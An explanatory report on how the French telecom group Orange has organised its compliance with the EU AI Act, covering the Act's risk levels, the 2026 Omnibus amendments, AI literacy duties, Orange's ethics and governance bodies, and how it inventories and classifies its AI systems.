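# How Orange organised its compliance with the EU AI Act: governance, AI inventories and AI literacy

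## What the AI Act requires of a company like Orange

Orange, formerly the state monopoly France Télécom, is a French telecommunications group with about 123,500 employees. It operates in 26 countries, mostly in Europe, Africa and the Middle East. Like most companies of its size, it both buys and builds AI. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has governed those activities since 1 August 2024. Its duties increase with the risk of the use and start on staggered dates. In July 2026 the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act, moving several of those dates and rewriting the article on staff training, one of the few that already applied to every company.

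The Act covers companies established in the EU, and companies elsewhere if people in the EU use their systems' output. It therefore probably doesn't cover a chatbot that an Orange subsidiary in Senegal runs for Senegalese customers, unless the parent company in France operates the system.

### Systems, providers and deployers

Article 3 of the Act contains the definitions, and Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, an online tool from a London law firm, reproduces the original text. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Inference is the main criterion. A model that has learned from past customers to predict which current ones are likely to cancel is an AI system, whereas a billing program that applies fixed rules written by people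 is not.

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority in its work. One company can be both, even for a single product, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Orange built Dinootoo, a generative AI assistant, for its own employees, so it is both provider and deployer of the tool. Orange also sells a version to businesses, in which case it is the provider and the customers are the deployers.

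The heaviest duties fall on providers, and a company can become one without meaning to. Under Article 25, a deployer that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This would happen, for example, if a personnel department used a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. The original maker must then provide documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

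### The four risk levels

The European Commission usually describes the Act as having four levels of risk, although the Act itself has no numbered scale. This is a fair description as long as the levels are applied to uses of AI rather than to the technology. For example, a call centre might have software that reads emotions from voices. Article 5 bans the company from using it on its agents, except for medical or safety reasons. If the company uses it on customers instead, the software is high-risk, and the company must tell the customers about it.

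The bans in Article 5 form the top level, "unacceptable risk". They also cover practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. The Omnibus added bans on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A deployer breaks these new bans only by using a system for that purpose. A provider may not market a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible. This provider rule concerns any company that sells an assistant able to generate images.

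An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is under Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. This covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if the product needs a third-party check. The list includes radio equipment, which could matter to Orange as a seller of routers, but under the Omnibus a third-party check no longer counts if it is required solely because of radio spectrum or interference. The second is under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas. One of these, employment, affects almost any large employer because it covers tools for recruitment, promotion and dismissal, for monitoring performance, and for allocating tasks based on a worker's behaviour or traits.

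Annex III also lists safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, the entry closest to an operator's core business. The Omnibus narrowed this entry by excluding tools used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. It is not obvious which telecom network tools this excludes. Software that switches off mobile antennas at night to save power looks like optimisation, but emergency calls run over the same antennas.

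The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and put it through a conformity assessment before release. The deployer has fewer duties, which are set out in Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must also inform the workers concerned and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

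A system listed in Annex III is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies for this exemption. The provider makes the assessment itself, must document it, and must register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but removed two items from the entry, including the short summary of the provider's reasons. Outsiders will be able to see there that a company has declared a recruitment tool exempt, and under which condition, but not its reasoning, which national authorities can still demand.

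The next level down carries transparency duties, set out in Article 50. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. Everything else, from spam filters to most forecasting tools, carries minimal risk, and the Act requires almost nothing for it beyond AI literacy. Makers of general-purpose models, the large models that others build on, have separate duties.

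### Why a company needs an inventory

The AI Act does not require a company to list all its AI systems. The closest provisions are much narrower. The entries in the EU database concern Annex III systems, and the technical documentation concerns individual high-risk systems. By contrast, Article 30 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, expressly requires a record of processing activities. The Omnibus amends the AI Act in 43 points but adds no equivalent requirement.

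In practice, a large company needs an inventory of its AI systems, because its duties under the Act depend on what each system is for, who made it and whom it affects. A company that does not know which tools its recruiters use cannot tell whether any of them is high-risk, or whether it is the provider of a tool or only its user. It also cannot fit training to the context in which the tools are used, as Article 4 requires.

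When a system was introduced also matters. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market or in service before they took effect only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that has sorted CVs with the same tool since 2025 can rely on this exemption only if it can show when that type and model of tool first came into use and what has changed since, which will be hard without a dated record.

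An inventory helps a company meet its obligations under the AI Act, but the Act does not require one and so prescribes no format. A regulator can penalise a company for obligations it misses because of a poor inventory, but not for the inventory itself. Without a prescribed format, two companies' published counts of "AI systems" may measure different things.

### The Omnibus and the calendar

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for those under Annex I. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay. Technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. Under the draft, the rules would apply after the Commission decided that the supporting standards were ready, or from a final date if it never did.

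The legislature preferred fixed dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June; the final text is dated 8 July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July. The Annex III duties, which would have begun six days later, are now delayed by sixteen months, and the Annex I duties by a year.

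As of December 2026 the calendar runs as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force of the Act |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy (Article 4), original bans (Article 5) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; rules on authorities and most penalties |
| 27 July 2026 | Omnibus in force, with the new Article 4 |
| 2 August 2026 | General application, including transparency duties (Article 50) |
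| 2 December 2026 | New bans on sexual material; marking of output by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, Annex I products |

The transparency rules already apply to companies with chatbots. Wery (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle*, set out the duties on chatbots, deepfakes and generated content just before they took effect in August. The four-month grace period for marking output ended on 2 December, when Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, told French readers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude must now "sign" what they produce. The grace period covered systems "placed on the market", whereas the high-risk exemption also mentions systems put into service. Read literally, that wording excluded an assistant that a company had supplied only to its own staff, so its output had to be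 marked from August. This matters much less now that both dates have passed.

### Article 4 on AI literacy

Unlike most of the Act's obligations, the AI literacy requirement in Article 4 applies to every provider and deployer, regardless of their systems' risk level. It has applied since 2 February 2025. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI systems in an informed way and to recognise their risks.

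The AI Act's original wording required companies to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI ..." among their staff and anyone else who operated or used AI systems on their behalf, including contractors. Companies had to consider these people's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people on whom the systems would be used.

The Commission's draft of November 2025 would have removed this duty from companies and instead required the Commission and the member states to encourage companies to train their staff. While the draft was pending, Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* noted that the existing duty still applied.

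The legislature did not go that far. Since 27 July 2026, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, taking the same factors into account. Under a new sentence, companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission and member states must support these efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples in addition to the literacy guidance it had already issued.

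The change is smaller than the headlines about simplification might suggest, since "to their best extent" had never amounted to a guarantee. The new text drops the word "sufficient", which gave regulators a standard, however vague, to measure a workforce against. A regulator can now ask whether a company took measures and whether they suit its staff and systems, but can hardly ask whether the staff learned enough. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union justified the change in recital 8 partly by the burden on smaller enterprises. Under the article, the Commission and member states must support smaller firms in particular, but companies of every size have the same duty, so a group with more than 120,000 employees benefits from the softer wording just as a small firm does.

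The old wording applied from February 2025 to late July 2026, while many companies were building their training programmes. The Omnibus did not soften Article 26, which from December 2027 requires the people who oversee Annex III systems to have the necessary competence and training.

### Supervision and fines

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that supervise compliance with the Act. France missed the deadline. Its Directorate-General for Enterprises, part of the economy ministry, published a plan on 9 September 2025. The plan, which the early 2026 analysis *EU AI Act Implementation* describes, would divide the work among seventeen existing authorities. The data protection authority CNIL would oversee fifteen types of use, the consumer and competition directorate DGCCRF fourteen, and the media regulator Arcom seven, though many of these would be shared between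 authorities.

The plan needed a statute, but the government withdrew the relevant provisions from its bill before submitting it to Parliament. According to the Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026), a committee summary of February 2026, the bill kept only an article on AI, which recalled that AI systems are subject to the Act, and the government promised to name the authorities in a later amendment. On 3 December 2026, actuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* reported that this bill had still not passed and that the government had just tabled another, which also deals with the AI Act. Orange has duties under the Act, but the French plan for supervising them still lacks a legal basis. CNIL keeps its existing powers under privacy law.

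The Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise any assistant that Orange builds on another company's model.

Article 99 caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for breaches of the main duties on high-risk systems and transparency, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. For a large company, the higher figure applies. Orange's revenue is roughly €40 billion a year, so its theoretical maximum fine is about €2.8 billion for a banned practice and €1.2 billion for breaching the main duties.

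Article 4 is not on that list, and the Omnibus added another item but not literacy. The Act therefore sets no specific fine for failing to train staff. However, Article 99 also requires member states to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act, so France could attach one to Article 4 in the law it has yet to pass. The AI Office has wider powers than the list gives national authorities. Under the new Article 75c, it can fine a breach of any applicable provision, up to the €15 million or 3% ceiling, but only for the systems it supervises.

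## Who oversees AI at Orange

The AI Act does not require companies to have an ethics board or an AI officer, whereas the GDPR requires many of them to appoint a data protection officer. Only providers of high-risk systems will need a formal quality management system that sets out who is responsible for what. Orange could therefore design its own oversight, and had much of it in place before the Act became law in 2024. It has described its advisers in some detail but said much less about who makes the decisions.

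### The Ethics Council and the Charter

Orange created its Data and AI Ethics Council in March 2021. When Orange published the Charter the Council had drafted, it described the Council as an "independent advisory body" with eleven members. Roxane Adle-Aiguier, who manages the Council's work inside the company, told Orange's research website that it had ten members in early 2025. A later Orange web page, *Ethical AI, our signature*, names eleven, mostly academics in law, philosophy and computer science. They include Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor and robotics expert, and Anne Bouverot, who used to run the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association.

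Adle-Aiguier said that the Council gives the Executive Committee, Orange's top management team, advisory opinions on the governance of AI in general or on individual uses "submitted to it". Her wording suggests that the Council sees only the cases that others send it, so a project that nobody inside Orange finds controversial may never reach it. The Council also monitors how the company applies the ethical principles that the Executive Committee has approved. On this account, the Executive Committee makes the decisions. The Council's past work includes recommendations for customer service staff, a review of the group's guidelines and a study of an image-recognition product.

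The Council is less independent than its membership suggests. Its members were outsiders, but when Orange published the Charter, Michaël Trabbia chaired the Council "by delegation" while serving as the group's Chief Technology and Innovation Officer, responsible for much of the technology it was assessing. Orange's later page on the Council does not name a chair. Orange's descriptions of the Council also don't include any case in which it advised against a project or management overruled it, so an outsider cannot tell how often its advice changes anything.

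Christel Heydemann, Orange's chief executive, and Trabbia signed the Charter in 2022. It has six principles:

- contributing to environmental and social wellbeing;
- respecting human autonomy and keeping AI under human supervision;
- equality, diversity and non-discrimination;
- privacy and careful governance of data;
- resilience and security;
- transparency about what AI is used for, with a clear chain of responsibility.

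These cover the same topics as the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group published in 2019, with transparency and accountability merged into one. The Charter applies to the whole group, including subsidiaries outside the EU. It is voluntary, and the AI Act sets no fine for breaking it.

### Ethics officers and researchers

The Council's principles are too general for a project manager to apply directly. Orange's research programme on ethical and responsible AI, which began in 2020 under Émilie Sirvent-Hien, helps turn them into working methods. Its researchers come from both technology and the human sciences, and they study fairness, the explainability of algorithms, the environmental impact of AI and what Sirvent-Hien called the culture of responsibility. They also take part in standardisation, which is useful preparation for the Act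 because a system that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover.

Sirvent-Hien said in the same interview that ethics officers in each country apply the guidelines and methods that her programme produces. Management follows their progress through indicators, such as the numbers of AI systems and trained employees. Neither she nor Adle-Aiguier said how much time the officers have for this work, whom they report to or whether they can refuse a project.

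One AI Ethics Officer, Muriel Moënza, works at Orange Business, the division that serves companies, where she is also Head of Data Governance. She leads the division's strategy for spreading the use of data and AI among its staff, partly to make operations more efficient. This combination probably lets her see projects early, when they are easier to change, but it also gives her a stake in the adoption of the tools whose ethics she oversees. Officers elsewhere in the group may have quite different jobs.

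The AI ethics officers are a separate network from Orange's Compliance Officers and Ethics Advisors. Orange's *Responsible governance* places the latter, who are present in every entity of the group, within a general ethics programme overseen by the board and its committees. The programme covers integrity and corruption, among other things, and is not specific to AI.

### Who can stop a project

Orange Business has described two bodies with a more formal role. Its Responsible AI Design Authority, a multidisciplinary group of experts, rates the risk of each AI project by its possible impact on individuals, society and critical sectors. A Responsible AI Committee provides what Orange Business calls a "decision-making structure" for complex questions about deployment, accountability and risk. Of the bodies in Orange's accounts of its AI governance, this committee comes closest to having binding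 authority.

It is unclear whether the two bodies cover consumer operations in France and Poland or only services for business customers, because Orange Business uses "we" for itself and sometimes for the whole group. For example, it claims a gender equality label for AI that the group obtained in 2020. Orange Business also does not explain whether the committee can block a project, or what happens when a team disputes its risk rating.

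Orange Business has a commercial interest in presenting its own governance as a model, which is a reason to read this account with some caution. The account appears in an article that offers customers help with AI Act compliance and ends by inviting them to contact the sales team. The article gives no results to support its claims about regular audits and "comprehensive" risk planning. The claims may still be true, and a company that sells compliance services would be more embarrassed than most if its own compliance failed.

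Orange's management sits above these bodies and has the ordinary powers of management in a French company. Orange's *有価証券報告書* (2026), the annual securities report it files in Japan, describes these powers. The chief executive has broad powers to act in the company's name. The Executive Committee runs the group's operations and monitors risk management and compliance, among other areas. The chief executive needs the board's prior approval for certain large investments, generally those above €200 million, or above €20 million if they fall outside the group's strategy. Few individual AI projects are likely to reach these thresholds.

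The chief executive can presumably halt any AI project but would hear of very few of them. None of Orange's descriptions of its AI bodies expressly gives anyone the power to stop a recruitment tool or a customer chatbot before it goes live, though privacy, security or purchasing staff may well have that power in practice. Orange will need to make clearer who has it by December 2027, when the people who oversee Annex III systems must have the authority to oversee them.

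### The Chief AI Officer

The executive whose title suggests the most control over AI has mainly had a commercial role. Steve Jarrett, who held the post before September 2026, described the work in *How Orange is realizing value from AI*, an interview with the telecom industry association TM Forum. His teams worked for the heads of Orange's operating companies and for its enterprise and wholesale businesses. One of his performance indicators was the value AI generated, which he expected to reach €300 million in 2025. A company-wide dashboard showed each local chief executive where that value came from.

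Jarrett used "governance" mostly to mean data management. A central team at Orange builds the tools and infrastructure, while each operating team is responsible for the quality, accessibility and freshness of its own data. This is meant to let employees use data across departments, so that a marketing manager can, for example, base a campaign on network quality. Jarrett also wanted to keep people involved in decisions made by AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, to prevent overspending and mistakes. He thought the company was still at "the crawling stage" of managing agents at scale. He again named data governance and agent management as key challenges, along with culture, in *Orange’s AI supremo Steve Jarrett*, a TelcoTitans article about the group's new strategy.

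Some of this would help with the AI Act, although Jarrett did not mention the law in the TM Forum interview. Providers of high-risk systems must control the quality of their training data, and deployers must ensure that the data they feed into such systems is relevant. Both are easier for a company that knows which team is responsible for each dataset. But data that is fresh and accurate enough for a sales campaign can still underrepresent some of the people a recruitment system will assess, one of the problems the Act's data rules address.

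Usman Javaid succeeded Jarrett on 1 September 2026. When Orange announced his appointment that June, it asked him to speed up and expand AI projects, and to make AI and AI agents central to networks, customer relations and business services. The group wants AI to generate more than €600 million in value by 2028. Orange did not say whether this figure is annual or cumulative, so it may not be a doubling of Jarrett's target.

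Javaid's published remit doesn't mention compliance or the AI Act. It comes closest in a general statement that Orange's position rests on trust and responsibility. Companies tend to announce appointments in terms of ambitions, so he may have compliance duties that Orange did not publicise. Having led product development, marketing and the data and AI transformation at Orange Business since April 2023, he also knows the part of the group that has described the most formal risk procedures. Still, the only target that Orange attached to his appointment is financial. He reports to Bruno Zerbib, who now holds Trabbia's former post as Chief Technology and Innovation Officer. If Zerbib also inherited the chair of the Ethics Council, he is responsible both for spreading AI through the company and for leading the body that advises on its ethics.

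### The board and its disclosures

In Orange's *2025 Yearbook*, the outgoing chairman, Jacques Aschenbroich, wrote that the board of directors oversaw the integration of data and AI into the group's operations in 2025, within a governance framework that "complies with regulatory obligations". He did not say what the board had examined or which of its committees had done the work. Most of the Act's duties did not yet apply in 2025, so his statement is not evidence that Orange complies with them. His successor, Frédéric Sanchez, previously chaired the board's Strategy and Technology Committee, so he is probably familiar with the subject.

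Listed companies also have to be more careful about what they claim when they report to investors. Orange (2026) filed its Universal Registration Document for 2025, its main annual report, with the French markets regulator on 2 April. The Japanese report, which Orange filed on 29 June, describes European law as it stood on 2 April. Its chapter on regulation summarises the AI Act in a few sentences. It mentions the first bans, the duties for general-purpose models, and the rules on high-risk systems and transparency due in August 2026, with a warning that the Omnibus might change the dates. It leaves out AI literacy, although that duty already applied to Orange. A second passage explains the Omnibus proposal.

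In the same chapter, Orange explains how several related laws apply to it. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, applies to Orange as a designer and seller of Livebox routers and other devices. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance concern it mainly as a supplier of IT services to financial firms. Orange also describes the AI Act, but does not explain what the Act requires of it, whether it considers itself mostly a provider or a deployer, or which of its uses of AI might be high-risk. Orange discusses its business risks in a separate chapter, so this omission does not show that it sees no risk in AI.

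### The "head start" claim

Adle-Aiguier made Orange's most direct statement about its readiness in the early 2025 interview, when she said that the officers, tools and risk management systems already in place gave the group a "head start". She also pointed to Orange's participation in the Commission's expert group, its contribution to the Commission's White Paper on AI, and the processes and training built around the Charter. But she added that Orange would have to pay particular attention to the specifics of the law. It was just starting to do so, with a first e-learning course and work in the business lines to assess the law's impact.

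Two dates in the interview are wrong. The interviewer asked whether Orange was ready for an Act that would "come into force in 2026". According to the European Commission, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its rules were due to apply in 2026. This error matters because the bans and the literacy duty took effect on 2 February 2025, just over a week before the Paris AI summit that the interview previewed. Orange was starting its first course on the law at about the time training became compulsory. Adle-Aiguier also said that Mari-Noëlle Jégo-Laveissière, a senior Orange executive, was on the Commission's expert group in 2016, but the Commission only set up that group in 2018. This error makes little difference to the argument, since Orange would still have had early access to the thinking behind the Act.

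An ethics process can help considerably with the AI literacy duty, since Article 4 prescribes no curriculum and a course on ethical AI counts towards it. A reviewer who looks for threats to human autonomy is also likely to notice manipulation or social scoring, both of which Article 5 bans. Ethics officers could oversee some high-risk systems with the right training and enough authority. Adle-Aiguier mentioned that Orange puts clauses on AI ethics into its supply contracts. Orange could use the same contracts to obtain the instructions and logs that a deployer needs, although a clause about values does not secure these by itself.

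An ethics review assesses whether a use of AI is acceptable, but most duties under the Act depend on the system's legal category and the company's role. Suppose that Orange builds a tool to rank job applicants and tests it thoroughly for bias. The tool might pass an ethics review, but it would still be high-risk under the Act. Orange would have the provider's duties, from technical documentation to the conformity assessment, and the employer's duty to inform its workers. These duties do not follow from the six principles, and meeting them requires lawyers and engineers.

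A review under the Charter can also raise concerns about a system that carries little risk under the Act. Jarrett told TM Forum that Orange uses predictive AI to suggest offers to customer service staff and treats each support call as a chance to sell. This system would probably carry minimal risk under the Act, but someone applying the Charter could reasonably ask whether it respects the needs of a caller who only wanted a repair. He also described a contact centre chatbot in Côte d'Ivoire that can check a customer's Orange Money balance before a purchase. The Charter covers that chatbot, but the Act probably does not.

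Orange had a head start in people and procedures but much less of one in the legal work, which is consistent with Adle-Aiguier's own qualification. Orange has since been less cautious. In *Ethical AI, our signature*, it wrote that regulation "is catching up to the commitments we've already made" and that it develops 100% of its new AI solutions according to the Charter's principles. It did not explain who checks this or how. The figure covers only new solutions that Orange develops, and Jarrett said that his teams' first choice was to license software or integrate open-source programs. It is unclear whether the figure includes tools that Orange buys, for which it would in many cases be a deployer under the Act.

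### The AI Pact

Orange has also signed the pledges of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme through which the Commission encourages organisations to prepare for the Act before its deadlines. Signatories commit to at least three actions: adopting an AI governance strategy and working towards compliance, identifying and mapping systems likely to be high-risk, and promoting AI literacy among their staff. The Commission lists more than 230 signatories, including Orange, Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and Vodafone. The list has no signing dates, so it does not show whether Orange was among the first group, which the Commission celebrated in September 2024.

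The pledges are not legally binding. The one on literacy overlaps with Article 4, while the other two go somewhat further than the law requires of most companies. More than half of the signatories made additional commitments, for example on human oversight or labelling deepfakes, but the Commission's list does not show which companies did.

The Commission invited signatories to report publicly on their progress in December 2025, a year after it published their commitments. According to its *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, all of them had "initiated internal processes" on the three core pledges, which could mean as little as a first meeting on each. The summary gives only totals, so it doesn't show how far Orange had got in mapping its high-risk systems.

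## How Orange counts its AI systems and sorts them by risk

Orange monitors how many AI systems it has, according to the head of its research programme on ethical AI, but it does not appear to have published the total or the legal risk level of any particular system. An outsider can still estimate the risk level of typical telecom uses of AI by comparing them with the text of the Act.

### What an inventory entry needs

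The most important thing to record about an AI system is what it is for. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The Commission published the draft in May and took comments until 23 June. The guidelines are not binding, but market surveillance authorities will probably use them as a benchmark, according to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

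For the purposes of the Act, a useful entry would contain at least the following.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Largely determines the risk level |
| Owner | Keeps the entry current and notices new uses |
| Supplier | Provides the instructions and technical documents |
| Role | Provider, deployer or both, each with its own duties |
| People affected | Employers must inform workers about high-risk systems; some Annex III uses concern only individuals |
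| Countries of use | The Act may not apply outside the EU |
| Risk level, with reasons | A provider that claims an exemption must document it |

The same software can fall into a different risk category depending on whom it affects. A tool that rates companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets is not high-risk under the draft, but one that also rates individuals is. A telecom operator sells to both, so an inventory entry that just reads "credit checks" would not be enough to classify the tool.

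### Why counting is difficult

Companies often get AI without setting out to buy it. A supplier can add an AI feature to HR software in a routine update. The customer may then be a deployer under the Act, with no new contract or project to prompt it to add the system to its inventory.

General-purpose assistants are hard to count for a different reason, which is that one assistant can have many uses. Orange Business tested Live Intelligence, its generative AI platform, on 50,000 of the group's employees before launching it. An inventory could list the platform as one system or list thousands of uses. The company doesn't need an entry for every meeting summary, but it does need to know if a recruiter starts using the assistant to rank applicants. Staff may not report such uses. Orange Business' *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 white paper for customers, cites an Ifop survey in which 68% of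 employees who used generative AI at work had not told their manager. The survey was not about Orange's own staff, and Orange Business sells a product meant to stop unauthorised use.

The European Commission would classify linked AI systems as a single system if together they influence a decision about a person, even if some of them would be exempt on their own. The same applies to AI agents that work together. An inventory that lists every component separately could therefore make a high-risk system look like several harmless ones.

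Orange also has to collect this information from subsidiaries in many countries, and they may differ on what counts as one system. In December 2025 it agreed to take full ownership of MasOrange, its Spanish joint venture, a deal that would add a large operator's tools to any group inventory.

### What Orange discloses

Émilie Sirvent-Hien, who leads the research programme, named three indicators when she spoke to Orange's research website in early 2025:

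- how many of the group's systems, products and services use AI;
- how many employees the group has trained;
- how many uses or projects the group's various units have studied or analysed for ethical issues.

She gave no totals. The first and last indicators would be most informative together, since they would show roughly how much of Orange's AI has had an ethical review. The comparison would not be exact because one counts systems and the other counts uses or projects. The first may also count some things twice, such as an assistant that Orange both uses and sells.

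The numbers Orange does publish are much narrower. In its 2025 Yearbook, Orange mentioned six uses of AI in customer service that were at the proof-of-concept stage or being rolled out. That count leaves out other departments and probably any customer service tools already fully in use. The headline figures in Orange Business' *Promoting access to responsible digital solutions* include the number of outside members on the Ethics Council, but not the number of AI systems or of reviews.

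Orange has not publicly named a register of its AI systems. The closest equivalent is an unnamed internal platform for managing AI models, mentioned in Orange Business' *Empowering ethical AI*. The platform provides central governance and privacy safeguards, but it also helps customers adopt generative AI, so it may be as much a commercial service as an internal control. A list of models would not be enough for the Act, because a company can use one model for many purposes.

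*Measuring what matters*, a 2026 Orange Business article by responsible AI consultant Abdoulaye Ba, gives more detail. Before a system goes live, Orange Business checks its risk classification, documentation and lines of responsibility against both the Charter and the AI Act. Standard templates record the data sources and the limitations of the model's design. Projects must meet governance, quality and performance requirements to advance, and managers follow the indicators on regional and global dashboards.

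This is the clearest public description of risk mapping in the group, and it suggests that at least one division can hold a project back. Ba did not say how many systems Orange Business had classified as high-risk or how many projects had failed a check. Because the procedure is designed for projects, it also would not by itself identify a tool that recruiters have used since 2022 or an AI feature added in an update.

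Orange Business has published a clearer description of a customer's inventory than of its own. In the white paper, Luc Barnaud, chief data and AI officer of the French banking group BPCE, said that his company was finalising an inventory of all its systems. It would then map and classify them, and apply the Act's obligations for each category.

The German operator Deutsche Telekom reviewed all its AI applications in the EU for banned practices and found no indication of any, according to its page *The EU AI Act at Telekom*. Every technology it uses or sells, which seems to include tools it buys, must go through a security and privacy review. That review has included an ethics assessment for AI since 2020 and has rules for classifying AI systems. But like Orange, Deutsche Telekom does not say on that page how many AI systems it has or how many are high-risk, and it carried out the check for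 banned practices itself.

### The computer vision review

Orange's best-documented review of individual AI uses concerns computer vision, software that recognises things in images. Orange Business sells this technology, and the Ethics Council studied seven uses of it to check that the offering followed ethical principles. Roxane Adle-Aiguier, who manages the Council's work, described the review in the same interview as Sirvent-Hien. She did not name the seven uses or say whether the Council had objected to any of them.

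Reviewing each use separately suits the Act because image recognition has no single risk level. A camera that checks packaging for defects would normally carry minimal risk, whereas software that picks people out of a crowd by their faces could be high-risk or even banned. Orange's Yearbook describes another product, Live Recognition, which scores the similarity of two photos so that a bank, for example, can verify a customer's identity. Annex III excludes software whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The exclusion would not apply if an Orange customer used the same technology to search for unknown people.

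The Council conducted an ethical review, and nothing Adle-Aiguier said suggests that it assigned legal categories. She called its recommendations and validation an advantage for the product and a guarantee of quality. That claim would be easier to assess if Orange published the recommendations.

### What "100%" means

Orange says it develops 100% of its new AI solutions according to the Charter's principles. This figure does not cover older systems still in use and may leave out bought software. Without the number of new solutions, readers can't tell whether it refers to a dozen projects or several hundred.

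A figure of 100% could be accurate if every team received the Charter and tried to follow it during development, even if nobody reviewed the results. Sirvent-Hien's third indicator would be better evidence because it counts completed ethical analyses.

The figure is also not a legal classification, because a system that follows the Charter can fall into any of the Act's risk levels except the banned one, and perhaps even that one if the reviewers miss something. For example, human supervision is one of the Charter's principles, but under the European Commission's draft a provider cannot make a high-risk system low-risk simply by adding a human to approve its decisions.

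### Applying the Act to five telecom uses

The classifications below apply the Act and the Commission's draft to uses common in the telecom industry. They are not Orange's own, and the details of a real system could change the result.

**Screening job applicants.** This is the clearest high-risk case. *Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. A tool that scores applicants is therefore high-risk, even if a recruiter reads every application and makes the final choice. The exemption for minor tasks is unlikely to apply, because scoring people on their experience and likely performance is profiling. Software that only removed duplicate applications might be exempt. Orange would be the provider if it built the scoring tool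 for its own use and normally the deployer if it bought one. Software that targets job advertisements is easy to overlook because it may belong to a marketing team that doesn't see its work as recruitment.

An ordinary customer service chatbot is subject to transparency duties but is not high-risk. In Romania, Orange added generative AI to a chatbot that directs calls, and reported that it now identified customers' intentions 85% of the time, up from 75%. Inferring from a caller's words that she wants to change her contract is not emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's voice or face. The chatbot could become high-risk if Orange used it for another task, such as assessing whether a customer could afford a new phone on credit.

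A small change in purpose can move a call centre's speech analysis software across several risk levels. Transcribing a call or summarising it for the next agent would normally carry minimal risk. Inferring from customers' tone, pitch and volume whether they are angry is high-risk, and the European Commission uses almost exactly this example. This use remains high-risk even if the company only wants satisfaction statistics or the software never identifies the caller. Detecting a raised voice counts as emotion recognition only if the software uses it to infer an emotion such as anger. Analysing only the words in a transcript would probably not count, since text is not biometric data.

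The AI Act generally bans inferring call agents' emotions, so a company that analyses customers' voices has to make sure that the software does not also infer its agents' emotions. If it instead uses transcripts to evaluate agents' performance, it avoids the ban, but the system is high-risk under the employment heading. In the Yearbook, Orange lists "advanced contact center analytics" among its uses of AI without explaining what the software analyses, so an outsider cannot classify it.

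For a time, managing network traffic was the most uncertain case for operators. Annex III covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, but *L'intelligence artificielle et les réseaux télécom* (2025), by the French telecom regulator Arcep, found that the industry did not know how broadly the term "safety component" applied. On a broad reading, it could include any part whose failure brings down the network. Few of the companies Arcep interviewed seemed to know the Act in detail. Operators expected their suppliers to take responsibility for compliance, which is mostly right for equipment they buy but not for tools they build themselves.

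The European Commission's draft is much narrower. A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevent harm to people or property. Software that predicts network load, optimises the network or manages fault tickets falls outside this definition. An AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre meets it and can be classed as high-risk. The high-risk rule applies only if a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. Outsiders may be unable to check this, since the draft allows for companies that keep their designation confidential.

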